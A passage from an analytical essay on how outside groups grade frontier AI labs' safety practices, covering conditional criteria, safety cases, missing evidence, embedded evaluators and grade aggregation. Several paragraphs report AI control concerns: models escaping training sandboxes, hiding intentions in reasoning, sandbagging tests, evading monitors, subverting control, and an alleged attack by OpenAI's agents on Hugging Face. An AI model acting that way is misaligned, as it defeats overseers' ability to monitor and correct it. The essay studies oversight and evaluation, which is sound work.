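Hendrycks also complained to Stein-Perlman that voluntary commitments earned many points although companies can easily break them. This is a fair warning. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI later released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), despite a commitment to share its evaluations. But Hendrycks relied on voluntary commitments himself. He was surprised that Microsoft scored only 1% for risk assessment, partly because the companies had promised the White House that they would do such assessments, though he also had other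 grounds, including an executive order.

A separate AI Lab Watch post on commitments takes a middle position. It recommends that labs take good actions, announce them, and demonstrate them where relevant. Because people disagree about the risks, labs can make their commitments depend on warning signs. One suggested commitment, which no lab had made when the post appeared, was to stop deploying a model once it had demonstrably tried to escape. Because this trigger is an event, an outsider who learned of it could tell whether the lab had kept its word, which is much harder with a promise to act when risks become "unacceptable".

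The post suggests another kind of condition for measures that would be costly and useless if only one lab took them. The lab could promise to take them if assured that all other frontier labs will too, and explain what would count as assurance. A grader could credit such a promise, but probably only if the explanation were specific enough for a rival to accept the offer.

### Customer checks at three labs

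Suppose a lab asks customers to prove who they are and where they work before its model gives them detailed help with biology. Three imaginary labs have models that are still too weak to help an attacker much.

Lab A already checks every customer. It has never written down why it does so, or what it would change for a stronger model.

Lab B doesn't check anyone's identity yet. It has built a system to do so, paid outsiders to try to get past it with false identities, and published the results. It has also said publicly that it will switch the system on before releasing any model that reaches a stated score on a named test of biological skill.

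Lab C has no system. Its framework says a risk committee reviews every new model and that the company is prepared to introduce checks once the committee finds that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon.

Suppose also that the grader wants to credit labs that will have working checks by the time the checks matter. A and B probably will, and C probably won't. The five forms give very different results, and the conditional form has two versions because of the problem with promises:

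| Form | Criterion | Labs it credits | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The lab checks its customers' identity | A | Fails B, whose current model doesn't need the checks |
| Outcome | No customer has used the lab's models to cause serious harm | A, B, C | Credits C because its model is weak |
| Process | The lab has a documented way of deciding when to introduce checks | B, C | Fails A, which already runs checks; credits C, which has no system to switch on |
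| Condition, if a promise is enough | The lab runs checks, or says it is ready to run them at a stated threshold | A, B, C | Credits C for a sentence in a document |
| Condition, if the lab must demonstrate readiness | The lab runs checks, or has shown that its system works and has published a trigger | A, B | None in this example |
| Argument | Outside reviewers accept the lab's case that misuse by customers will remain an acceptable risk as its models improve | B, if its tests convince the reviewers | Fails A, which has never written down its reasons; could credit a persuasive case with weak evidence |

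The strict conditional criterion does best, but the example favors it by assuming that customer checks work, that A's checks are good enough to stop a determined attacker, and that B has set its trigger low enough. In practice, the grader would have to judge all three. Applying Stein-Perlman's proviso that the threshold must not be too high still requires knowing how capable a model must be before the checks matter, which nobody yet knows.

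One response is to set the threshold deliberately low. Under METR's template policy for developers whose models are still below the frontier, a developer tests its most advanced models during development and before deployment, and adopts stricter measures if any of them exceeds the thresholds. The thresholds are conservative because simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for dangerous abilities. The developer also forecasts how much computing power it would take to train a model that exceeds them. With a low threshold, some labs will introduce safeguards before they need them, but for customer checks that seems a minor drawback.

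A grader who doesn't know the right level for a trigger can also check whether an outsider could tell that a model had reached it, and how long the safeguard takes to switch on. If B's system takes two months, B must either set its trigger early or be willing to hold back a model for that long. C does badly on both questions, because only its committee can say when a model has reached the trigger, and it has no system to time.

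The same wording helps with the open release of weights. A lab that lets anyone download its model can't check who uses it, so it will always fail a criterion that requires customer checks. Under a strict conditional criterion, this lab could earn credit by showing that it tests each model before release and will keep the weights private above a published threshold. It should also have withheld a model on these grounds at least once, or have convincingly rehearsed doing so, since a lab that has always released everything has given little evidence that it can hold a model back.

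A well-worded criterion can still fail if the grader accepts only some kinds of evidence. SaferAI reads only safety frameworks, so Lab A would get no credit for checks that its framework doesn't mention. SaferAI has faced this problem with Anthropic, which described open-ended red-teaming in 2022. Stelling and colleagues say that if Anthropic's current framework doesn't mention the practice, it is unclear whether to give credit for it, because Anthropic may have stopped. They say companies should document such practices publicly, but for Lab A, documenting the checks would raise the score without making anyone safer.

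A promise can earn partial credit. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" lower than "we will", because one purpose of a framework is to let people examine a company's plans before the danger arrives. A grader could likewise give C a little credit for stating a condition in public, but reserve most of the credit for labs that have something ready to use.

### Two routes to one goal

For some criteria where a company can reach one goal in more than one way, SaferAI scores each way separately and keeps the higher score. For example, a company that doesn't test its models robustly itself can still get full marks if it has outsiders do so. Stelling and colleagues also accept outside audits in place of firm public commitments for some criteria, because an auditor can verify what a company does.

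Suppose a company's internal testing deserves 10% and its outside testing 90%. Taking the maximum gives the company 90%, while taking the average gives it 50%. Averaging would penalise the company for not doing the same job twice. It would also push companies towards the grader's preferred combination of methods, which is a bad idea when nobody knows the best combination.

A conditional criterion is a special case of this rule. One route is running customer checks now, the other is showing readiness, and the lab gets the higher of the two scores. This makes the trouble with promises easy to fix, because the grader can cap the readiness route at, say, 25% for a lab that has only made a promise and lift the cap when the lab demonstrates a working system.

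Taking the maximum is right only if either route is enough. Outside testers may be more willing to report bad news, while a company's own staff may have more time and better access to the model. If each group tends to find problems that the other misses, a company that uses both is safer than a company that uses only one, but the rule gives them the same score. When a practice is unsettled, the grader often won't know whether one route can replace the other, so she might give most of the marks for the better route and a few for having both.

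Taking the maximum also inflates scores when grading is unreliable. Suppose two routes both deserve 50%, but the grader is equally likely to give each of them 25%, 50% or 75%. The higher score will average about 61%, so a company gains simply by having two routes to grade.

### Safety cases

A criterion can require a lab to argue that its system is safe enough, using whatever evidence it has, without specifying any practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular operational context. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. They are appealing when nobody knows the right practice, because the lab must defend its choice of safeguards and the grader doesn't have to choose them.

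Stelling and colleagues list three arguments that safety cases for frontier AI typically use. A lab can argue that its model isn't capable of the harm, that its safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. All three imaginary labs could use the first argument about customer misuse today, because their models are too weak. That argument stops working when the models improve, and C would then have no evidence for the second argument. A criterion should therefore specify whether the case must cover only the current model or also the next one.

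Anthropic expects a safety case to be a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It thinks a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible. It called its published examples sketches and noted that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages, which would be a lot to read for a grader comparing nine or twelve companies.

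In September 2026, OpenAI applied the idea to training rather than to finished models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, though OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and doubts that such a case can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor. The proposal followed a series of security incidents, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

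The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the measures that OpenAI's guidelines recommend. A competent auditor with access could quickly confirm that a lab has taken some of them. One is to keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, for example in storage that nobody can overwrite. Another is to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model doesn't learn to conceal its intentions in that reasoning.

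Other parts need much more judgement. OpenAI recommends testing the sandbox, the closed environment that holds a model during training, by having versions from partway through training try to break out. If they fail, the evaluator has to decide why. The sandbox may be strong. The versions tested may also have been too weak, in which case a later one could still escape, or they may have been hiding their abilities and not tried very hard.

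The guidelines also call for live monitoring that catches a high share of misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically. To measure that share exactly, a lab would need to know about every such action, including the ones its monitor missed. It can instead plant bad actions and count how many the monitor catches, but the result covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody thought to plant.

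OpenAI also proposes that developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds for blocking a run. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests. As with Lab B's trigger, an evaluator would have to judge whether the threshold was low enough, but there is even less experience to guide that judgment.

Finally, the evaluator would have to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient together. To turn a list of good safeguards into a safety case, the company must argue that in combination they keep the risk within its stated tolerance. One safeguard may cover a weakness in another, but a single failure may also defeat several at once, as when a model that escapes its sandbox can also disable the monitor.

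*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument is awkward to make about training, because the purpose of training is to change the model, whereas an aircraft design stays much the same after approval. A sound case could be out of date within days, so an evaluator would also have to judge when the lab must stop and write a new one. The guidelines also leave out deployment, both inside and outside the company, so a lab could have an excellent safety case for training and still sell the finished model without checking who the buyers are.

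The value of an argument also depends on who reviews it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both bodies are part of OpenAI's own structure, and an outside grader can't tell whether they are strict unless they publish their objections and the company's answers.

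A safety case should count on a scorecard only if it has passed review by people who could read all of it and were free to say that it fails. Buhl and colleagues discuss what still has to happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions, and independent review of this kind seems essential. Without such reviewers, the grader can only record that a safety case exists. The criterion then goes back to requiring a particular measure, and a lab can meet it with a document that nobody outside the company has read.

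## What evidence outsiders can get, and how to treat gaps

A grader gets most of her evidence from the companies she is grading, and they choose what to publish and which of her questions to answer. She can also use the results of standard tests and reports from journalists and former employees. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could eventually fill some of the gaps in the evidence.

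### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is good evidence of what a company has promised, but much weaker evidence of what the company does. It covers future models as well as current ones, and a reader can compare it with the previous version to see which promises the company has removed.

For its first ratings, in 2024, SaferAI looked at everything the companies had made public, including research papers and system cards (also called model cards). It now reads only frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues give three reasons for the change. A framework commits the company to keep doing something, while a paper or system card may describe something it did once. Some companies publish far more than others, so counting everything could favor the larger ones. System cards also vary so much in detail, even within one company, that they are hard to grade consistently.

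Stelling and colleagues concede that this choice gives too low a score to a company with good practices and a thin framework, and too high a score to one that doesn't follow its detailed framework. The first error troubles them less, because they chose criteria about things they think companies should document publicly. A company may worry that detailed promises expose it to liability, but they reply that frameworks are meant to provide this accountability. That reply is reasonable if the score is a grade for the document, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know which lab is safer.

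Their example of the second error is xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025. A grader who reads only the framework gives xAI credit for promising to share its evaluation results and has nowhere to record that the company broke that promise.

xAI's draft framework had also contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them. The final version, published that August, left the thresholds out. xAI could object that a draft isn't binding. But a grader would want to know that a company had dropped a limit its own model had just passed, and she can find this out only by comparing both versions with the model's results.

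A system card is closer to practice because it covers tests on a particular model. It shows which tests the company reports having run and what they found. It can't show whether the testers tried hard enough to bring out everything the model can do, or what happened before they started. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders who see only the final version, shortly before release, arrive too late for some of the worst risks. The company may have been using the model internally for months by then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs.

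### Surveys, benchmarks and the press

The Future of Life Institute collects a wider range of evidence for its AI Safety Index. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered material up to June 3, mostly from the companies' own publications but also from benchmark results and news reports. In April it also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on subjects they rarely discuss in public. Sixteen questions cover whistleblowing policies, and others cover internal use of models and whether outside testers have financial or other ties to the company.

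With a survey, outsiders can ask every company the same questions and learn about unpublished practices. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, so the panel had to rely on survey answers and related documents for Google DeepMind and Meta. But a company can decline to answer. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, while xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

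The five companies that replied to the survey took the top five places in the Index. Replying may raise a company's score, because it gives the panel more to credit and is itself one of the 37 indicators. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to reply. These explanations can't be separated using the ranking alone, but Z.ai finished only a hundredth of a grade point ahead of Alibaba Cloud, and replying to the survey could by itself account for a gap that small.

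An honest answer can also hurt the company that gives it. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external testing relates to its internal use of models. It said that external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute now recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they received no such recommendation.

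The institute can't check what companies tell it. It assumes their official statements are true and calls this "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". Having graders discount each statement by their own guess at the company's honesty isn't obviously better, since they would then partly be grading the company's reputation.

Outside groups such as Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models produce benchmark results, so readers don't have to take the company's word for them, but the results reveal little about how a developer behaves. The panel found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results better than expected, yet gave the company an F for risk assessment. Some reviewers regarded passing these benchmarks as "basic functionality".

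Journalists and whistleblowers can contradict a company's account of itself. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but the panel marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that barred someone from disparaging it. This evidence is patchy because reporters cover famous companies more and employees talk more freely in some countries than in others. A company may therefore have no known scandals only because nobody has investigated it.

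The Index's reviewers disagreed about how to treat such a company. Some found "not much to evaluate" on governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers there.

Lawsuits may become another source of evidence. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general claims the company had 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That number is only an allegation for now, but a court can make a company hand over records that it would never attach to a survey.

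### A substitute for evidence on model security

These sources are of little use for assessing some important practices. For example, companies rarely disclose how they protect their models' weights, so the Future of Life Institute instead looks at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their AI systems.

The substitute measures how well a company assesses the damage its model could do to other people's computers. A good assessment doesn't show how hard it would be to steal the model from the company's own computers.

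The two are probably related. A company that employs good security researchers may use them for both jobs, and one that has discovered how well its model can hack has more reason to guard it. But the proxy is least reliable when a stolen model could do the most harm. A lab could test its model thoroughly, find that it is excellent at hacking, publish the results, and still keep the weights on a poorly protected server. It would do well on the proxy even though its model would be easy to steal and dangerous in a thief's hands.

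The Index covers some promises about security elsewhere. Its panel gave Google DeepMind credit for a framework that maps the company's protections to security levels developed by RAND, an American research institute. The framework is evidence of the security the company is aiming for. The Index's publisher could mark the security it has achieved as "not assessed", which would at least keep readers from taking a grade for the company's aims as a grade for its results.

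### Scoring promises to the White House

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did try to grade the protection of weights directly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scores 16 companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration. Fifteen signed in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024.

The commitments included phrases such as "empowering trust and safety teams", which were too vague to grade directly. The researchers took 30 phrases word for word from the commitments, turned each into a yes-or-no indicator, and worked out specific tests as they went. Only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety, which required a company's documents to identify such a team and indicate that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

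Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. This agreement is decent but not remarkable, since two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

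The companies scored worst on security of model weights, which had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft got two points each, and no company got all three. The paper's abstract gives the average as 17%, while its results section gives 22.9%. The companies' individual scores imply 8 points out of a possible 48, which matches the lower figure.

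Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, and gave a company zero if they found no adequate documentation. The scores therefore do not show that most of these companies leave their models unguarded. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too much openness about security could weaken it, but a company that announces it has an insider threat programme reveals very little to a thief. At least one company met each of the three indicators, which suggests that the others could disclose more.

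The study also shows how much scores depend on the treatment of indicators that don't apply. The average score for watermarking (marking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it) was 92%. Half the companies got full marks because they didn't make audio or visual models and so had nothing to mark. Yet companies that largely don't develop models got zeros for failing to show how they protect model weights.

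Assessments that rely on companies' own documents tend to pick up the companies' good deeds. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

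### Three rules for missing evidence

Suppose a scorecard has ten equally weighted criteria. A grader finds evidence on six, and the lab averages 50% on those, but it has published nothing about the other four. The lab gets 30% if she scores those four as zero and 50% if she leaves them out. She can also report a range, from 30% if the lab deserves nothing on the four to 70% if it deserves full marks.

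The choice affects what the lab will publish next. Suppose the lab knows that it deserves 20% on each of the four. If it disclosed everything, it would score 38%.

| Rule | Score if the lab stays silent | Score if it discloses everything | Effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as zero | 30% | 38% | Gains 8 points |
| Leave the criteria out | 50% | 38% | Loses 12 points |
| State bounds | 30–70% | 38% | Replaces a wide range with one figure |

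Leaving criteria that lack evidence out of a lab's score rewards the lab for hiding its weak spots. Omitting them is fair only if the gaps are unrelated to quality, for example because the grader ran out of time. That is rarely true when a company chooses not to disclose something.

Scoring silence as zero rewards disclosure, because publishing anything that earns any points raises the score. But it also rewards paperwork, since the grader often can't tell a working practice from a well-written description of one. And it can be very unfair to a lab with a good reason for secrecy. If the lab deserved 90% on each of the four hidden criteria, its true score would be 66%, more than twice what it got.

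Of the three, bounds represent uncertainty most honestly, but they are hard to summarize in a headline. If Wang and colleagues had used them, OpenAI would have scored between 83% and 100% and Apple between 13% and 100%, because a zero in their study may mean only that they found no proof. The ranges overlap, so nobody could say for certain which company had done better. The incentive bounds create depends on how readers use them. A cautious investor who looks at the lower end gives labs a reason to disclose, while a reader who takes the midpoint gives the lab in the example 50%, the same as if the grader had left the criteria out.

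A grader can treat missing evidence differently for each criterion, depending on whether a lab that had the practice would have a reason to keep quiet about it. A bug bounty pays outsiders to report flaws, so it can't work unless they know about it. A lab's silence about a bug bounty is therefore strong evidence that it doesn't have one, and zero is a fair score. Labs do have reasons to keep quiet about how they protect their weights, so upper and lower bounds on the score are better for that criterion.

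SaferAI also gives a zero when a company's framework doesn't mention something. This is fair as a grade for the framework, because the grader has read the whole document. The zero becomes a guess only if someone uses it to judge what the company does.

The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain and lets its reviewers use their own judgement. Their disagreement over governance shows that they treat a lab's silence differently. The institute averages their grades, so a reader can't tell how much of a D or an F reflects bad practice and how much reflects a reviewer's view of silence. The institute could fix this fairly easily by asking reviewers to mark which grades rest mainly on missing evidence.

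### Letting evaluators inside

Outsiders who are given access to a lab can replace some of these guesses with evidence. Stelling and colleagues say that without independent auditing, outsiders cannot distinguish a lab that has good practices but documents them thinly from one that has good documents but follows them poorly.

Outside reviewers had some inside access before 2026. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. METR tried to indicate which of its conclusions drew on this material. Such a review goes much deeper than a survey, but the company still chooses which documents to hand over.

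At least one state will require independent audits by law, starting in 2028 under Illinois' SB 315. The Future of Life Institute's panel welcomed the law but warned that it will matter only if the state enforces it rigorously and the audits don't become a formality.

In a voluntary White House accord in September 2026, six companies agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). CNBC reported in October that nobody had settled who would pay these evaluators, what access they would have or how they would report.

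About two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Both companies have since started:

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Narrow questions about biological risk |
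| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests miss anything |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Among outside evaluators, METR has the best terms, which Anthropic announced in October (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). They can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can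 say publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much.

Other evaluators have less freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic also pays Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from a group of evaluators opposing such commercial ties.

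The programme OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower than Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's promise.

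The limits on conversation matter because employees know what the documents leave out. Employees may also be nervous about talking. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the three wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an evaluator can learn little from interviews if staff think they could be fired for talking.

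### What the inside evaluators measure against

An auditor can check whether a company does what its framework promises, or she can judge whether those promises are enough. To check compliance, she can use the framework as her criterion, and she would catch a missing model card immediately. But a company could make compliance easier by promising less, as under SB 53. Judging whether the promises are enough requires a standard that nobody has.

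So far, the embedded evaluators have no common standard to apply. OpenAI told NPR that no standard exists for this kind of evaluation and that it hopes to help establish best practices. Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it has previously worked with choose their own criteria (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). OpenAI has proposed that companies and evaluators agree on scope and access before testing, and that evaluators disclose their methods and conflicts of interest. These are sensible rules for running an evaluation, but they don't specify what a lab has to do to pass one.

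Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that evaluators can proceed without an agreed standard by trying to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. For example, if a lab claims that its monitoring would catch a model sabotaging its own training, the evaluator looks for ways a model could do so unnoticed. The evaluator can test this claim without knowing the best way to monitor a model. But if a lab claims very little, the evaluator has few claims to test, so somebody still has to decide which claims a lab should make.

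Apollo has chosen its questions at OpenAI around one danger, that a model might subvert attempts to align or control it. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months examining whether training gives models an incentive to subvert control, whether tests can bring the behaviour out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour like deception. A good report from either would be valuable, but neither project is designed to produce a score for OpenAI as a whole.

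These reports could still help a grader with missing evidence. Take the lab that scored between 30% and 70% because four of its ten criteria were hidden. Suppose an embedded evaluator sees everything and publishes only that the lab deserves at least 25% on each of the four. That would narrow the range to 40–70% without revealing anything useful to a thief. The evaluator must also be free to say what she couldn't examine, or readers may assume she found no problems in the areas her report doesn't mention. Apollo has secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

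Comparing labs will be harder. METR is the obvious group to compare Anthropic and OpenAI on safety, since it is the only evaluator in the table working at both. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. The companies understandably fear that their secrets will reach a rival. If METR's team at OpenAI is under similar restrictions, METR may be unable to compare what the two teams find.

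## Setting scores and combining them

After collecting evidence, a grader scores the company on each criterion and usually combines those scores into one. When nobody knows which practices are sufficient, she can't be sure what deserves full marks. She also has to decide how far a company's strengths can make up for its weaknesses.

### What full marks can mean

SaferAI's graders score each criterion at one of seven levels: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The levels are closer together at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think graders need more precision to tell a bare mention from no mention than to separate two frameworks in the middle. A framework gets 10% if it barely acknowledges the criterion, 50% if it is decent but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets "the highest possible standard".

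Full marks make sense for a criterion such as having an executive responsible for risk, because there isn't much left to add once a framework establishes the post with real powers and a defined reporting line. Full marks make less sense for assurance processes, which are meant to show that a capable model won't do harm. Nobody knows what the highest possible standard for these processes would be, so 100% could only mean that the framework is as good as the grader can imagine.

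The letter grades in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* include an E and apply to seven criteria, which address three questions:

| Category | Question | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence | Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff who carry it out |
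| Assurance | Can outsiders confirm both? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

The criteria come with 21 indicators, which graders consider but would not normally grade one by one. When grading robustness, for example, they look at safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision.

To earn an A, a framework must fully satisfy the criterion, leave almost nothing to improve and show effort that clearly matches the stakes. These tests usually give the same result when the right practice is known, but they can give different results when it isn't. For example, a company might put hundreds of people to work on the problem of deceptive models and include every known safeguard in its framework. The effort would be impressive and nobody could suggest more than a small improvement, but the safeguards might still be too weak. One grader could give this framework an A and another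 a D while agreeing on all the facts, because the rubric doesn't specify which test takes priority.

The paper leans towards judging credibility by the result. It defines the criterion as how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable, and adds that a high mark need not depend on current best practice. The ideal framework might even bar a company from training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe. Every existing framework could fail by this standard, which is coherent but hard to apply. The paper tells graders to look for a plausible causal chain, empirical evidence and expert agreement, but warns that scientific evidence will often not exist yet and that expert agreement is weak evidence.

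Effort is easier to judge than results. A grader with access to a company can find out how many people work on a problem and whether the company has ever delayed a release, even if she doesn't know whether its methods work. Grading effort seems fair when the problem is unsolved. But effort should probably get its own grade, so that readers don't mistake a company that is trying hard for one that has succeeded.

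The Future of Life Institute's seven experts give each company a letter grade in each domain they assess. Their grading sheets describe absolute standards, so the best company doesn't automatically get an A. In practice, reviewers give an A for doing what they think a company ought to do. In existential safety, that would presumably require a credible plan for controlling AI that exceeds human abilities. The institute reports that one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

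Leaving the top of the scale empty is better than grading on a curve, which would have given some company an A for a plan the panel doesn't believe in. But a reader can't tell whether a D+ means the company is far behind what it could do today, or that it is doing as well as anyone can and this isn't enough. In the first case the company should catch up with known practice, but in the second it may need to slow down until somebody solves the problem. A scorecard could separate the two cases by giving one mark against the best known practice and another against what would be sufficient, with "unknown" allowed for the second mark.

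The institute converts letters to numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averages them, and converts the result back to a letter. It appears to round down. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is a C+, although it is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). xAI's 0.65 is an F because it is 0.05 short of the 0.7 needed for a D-. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C in the results table but a C+ in the accompanying text. These differences are small, but they matter because newspapers will print the letter grades.

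### Whether a commitment is present and whether it is good

SaferAI's criteria check only whether a commitment is present. As Stelling and colleagues point out, a company can score well for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

Suppose two companies each set a threshold for biological risk. The first writes four pages, with definitions, a testing schedule and a justification, and says it will add safeguards when a model can guide an amateur through every step of making a weapon. The second writes one sentence, saying it will add safeguards as soon as a model outscores biology graduates on a named test. SaferAI's scale would give the first company a higher score, though the second would probably act much earlier.

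The upper levels of the scale mention quality. A score of 75% requires "expertise and careful consideration", and 90% requires mastery of the subject. The descriptions also refer to how thorough the implementation appears. But the graders can judge only how expert and thorough the text seems, which gives an advantage to companies with good policy writers.

Checking whether a framework includes something works better for some criteria than for others. Most of the value of a commitment to tell the government about serious incidents comes from making it, while nearly all of the value of a capability threshold depends on where the company sets it.

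Grading quality directly can make scores less reliable. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* includes a credibility criterion, which assesses whether a framework would work, the question readers most want answered. It acknowledges that graders may score criteria like this inconsistently, that few people have the expertise to apply them, and that the middle tiers will be hard to tell apart. SaferAI's checklists are narrower, so two graders should agree more often, but the scores are a somewhat less valid measure of quality.

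Stelling and colleagues say that assessing quality would require internal documents and data on whether safeguards perform as intended. This evidence would settle many questions, such as how often a filter blocks harmful requests. It might not settle whether a threshold is too high, since the company itself may not know how capable its model must be to become dangerous.

### Getting graders to agree

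SaferAI had one researcher score the criteria in three parts of its scheme and a second researcher score risk governance. Two more then reviewed every score, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. When a company updated its framework during the assessment, the team rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency.

Reviewing the scores probably catches many mistakes, but it doesn't measure their reliability, because the reviewers could see the original scores and people who start from somebody else's number tend to end up near it. To find out how often two graders would agree, SaferAI would need a second researcher to score a sample of frameworks from scratch, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

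Surveying more experts reduces the error in their average grade. If one reviewer's grade is typically off by a whole letter, the average of seven independent reviewers is off by a little under 0.4 of a letter, and the average of 20 by about 0.2. The rubric paper recommends more than 20 participants but says this will often be impossible because so few people have the expertise. Some of the Future of Life Institute's domain grades come from fewer than seven people because not every reviewer grades every domain.

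Averaging reviewers' scores only reduces errors that the reviewers don't share. If most of a panel are academics, they may all overrate companies that publish a lot of research, and adding more academics won't correct that.

Discussion in a Delphi study can correct errors caused by missing information, but it also makes grades converge for social reasons. Close agreement afterwards therefore doesn't show that another panel would have reached the same result. The organisers could publish the grades from both before and after the discussion, since the earlier grades would show how reliable the method is and the later ones would probably be the better estimate.

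Published rationales let a reader find out why she disagrees with a score, though they don't make graders agree. For each of its scores, SaferAI publishes the passages it relied on, its reasoning and a suggested improvement, more than 100,000 words in all. A company that thinks the grader misread its framework can point to the sentence where the mistake occurs. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence and many of its reviewers' comments but keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader who sees a C can't tell whether every reviewer gave a C or some gave an A and others an F. The institute could publish the range of grades without names. This would be especially useful for unsettled practices, where disagreement among reviewers is worth reporting in its own right.

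### Recalculating AI Lab Watch's totals

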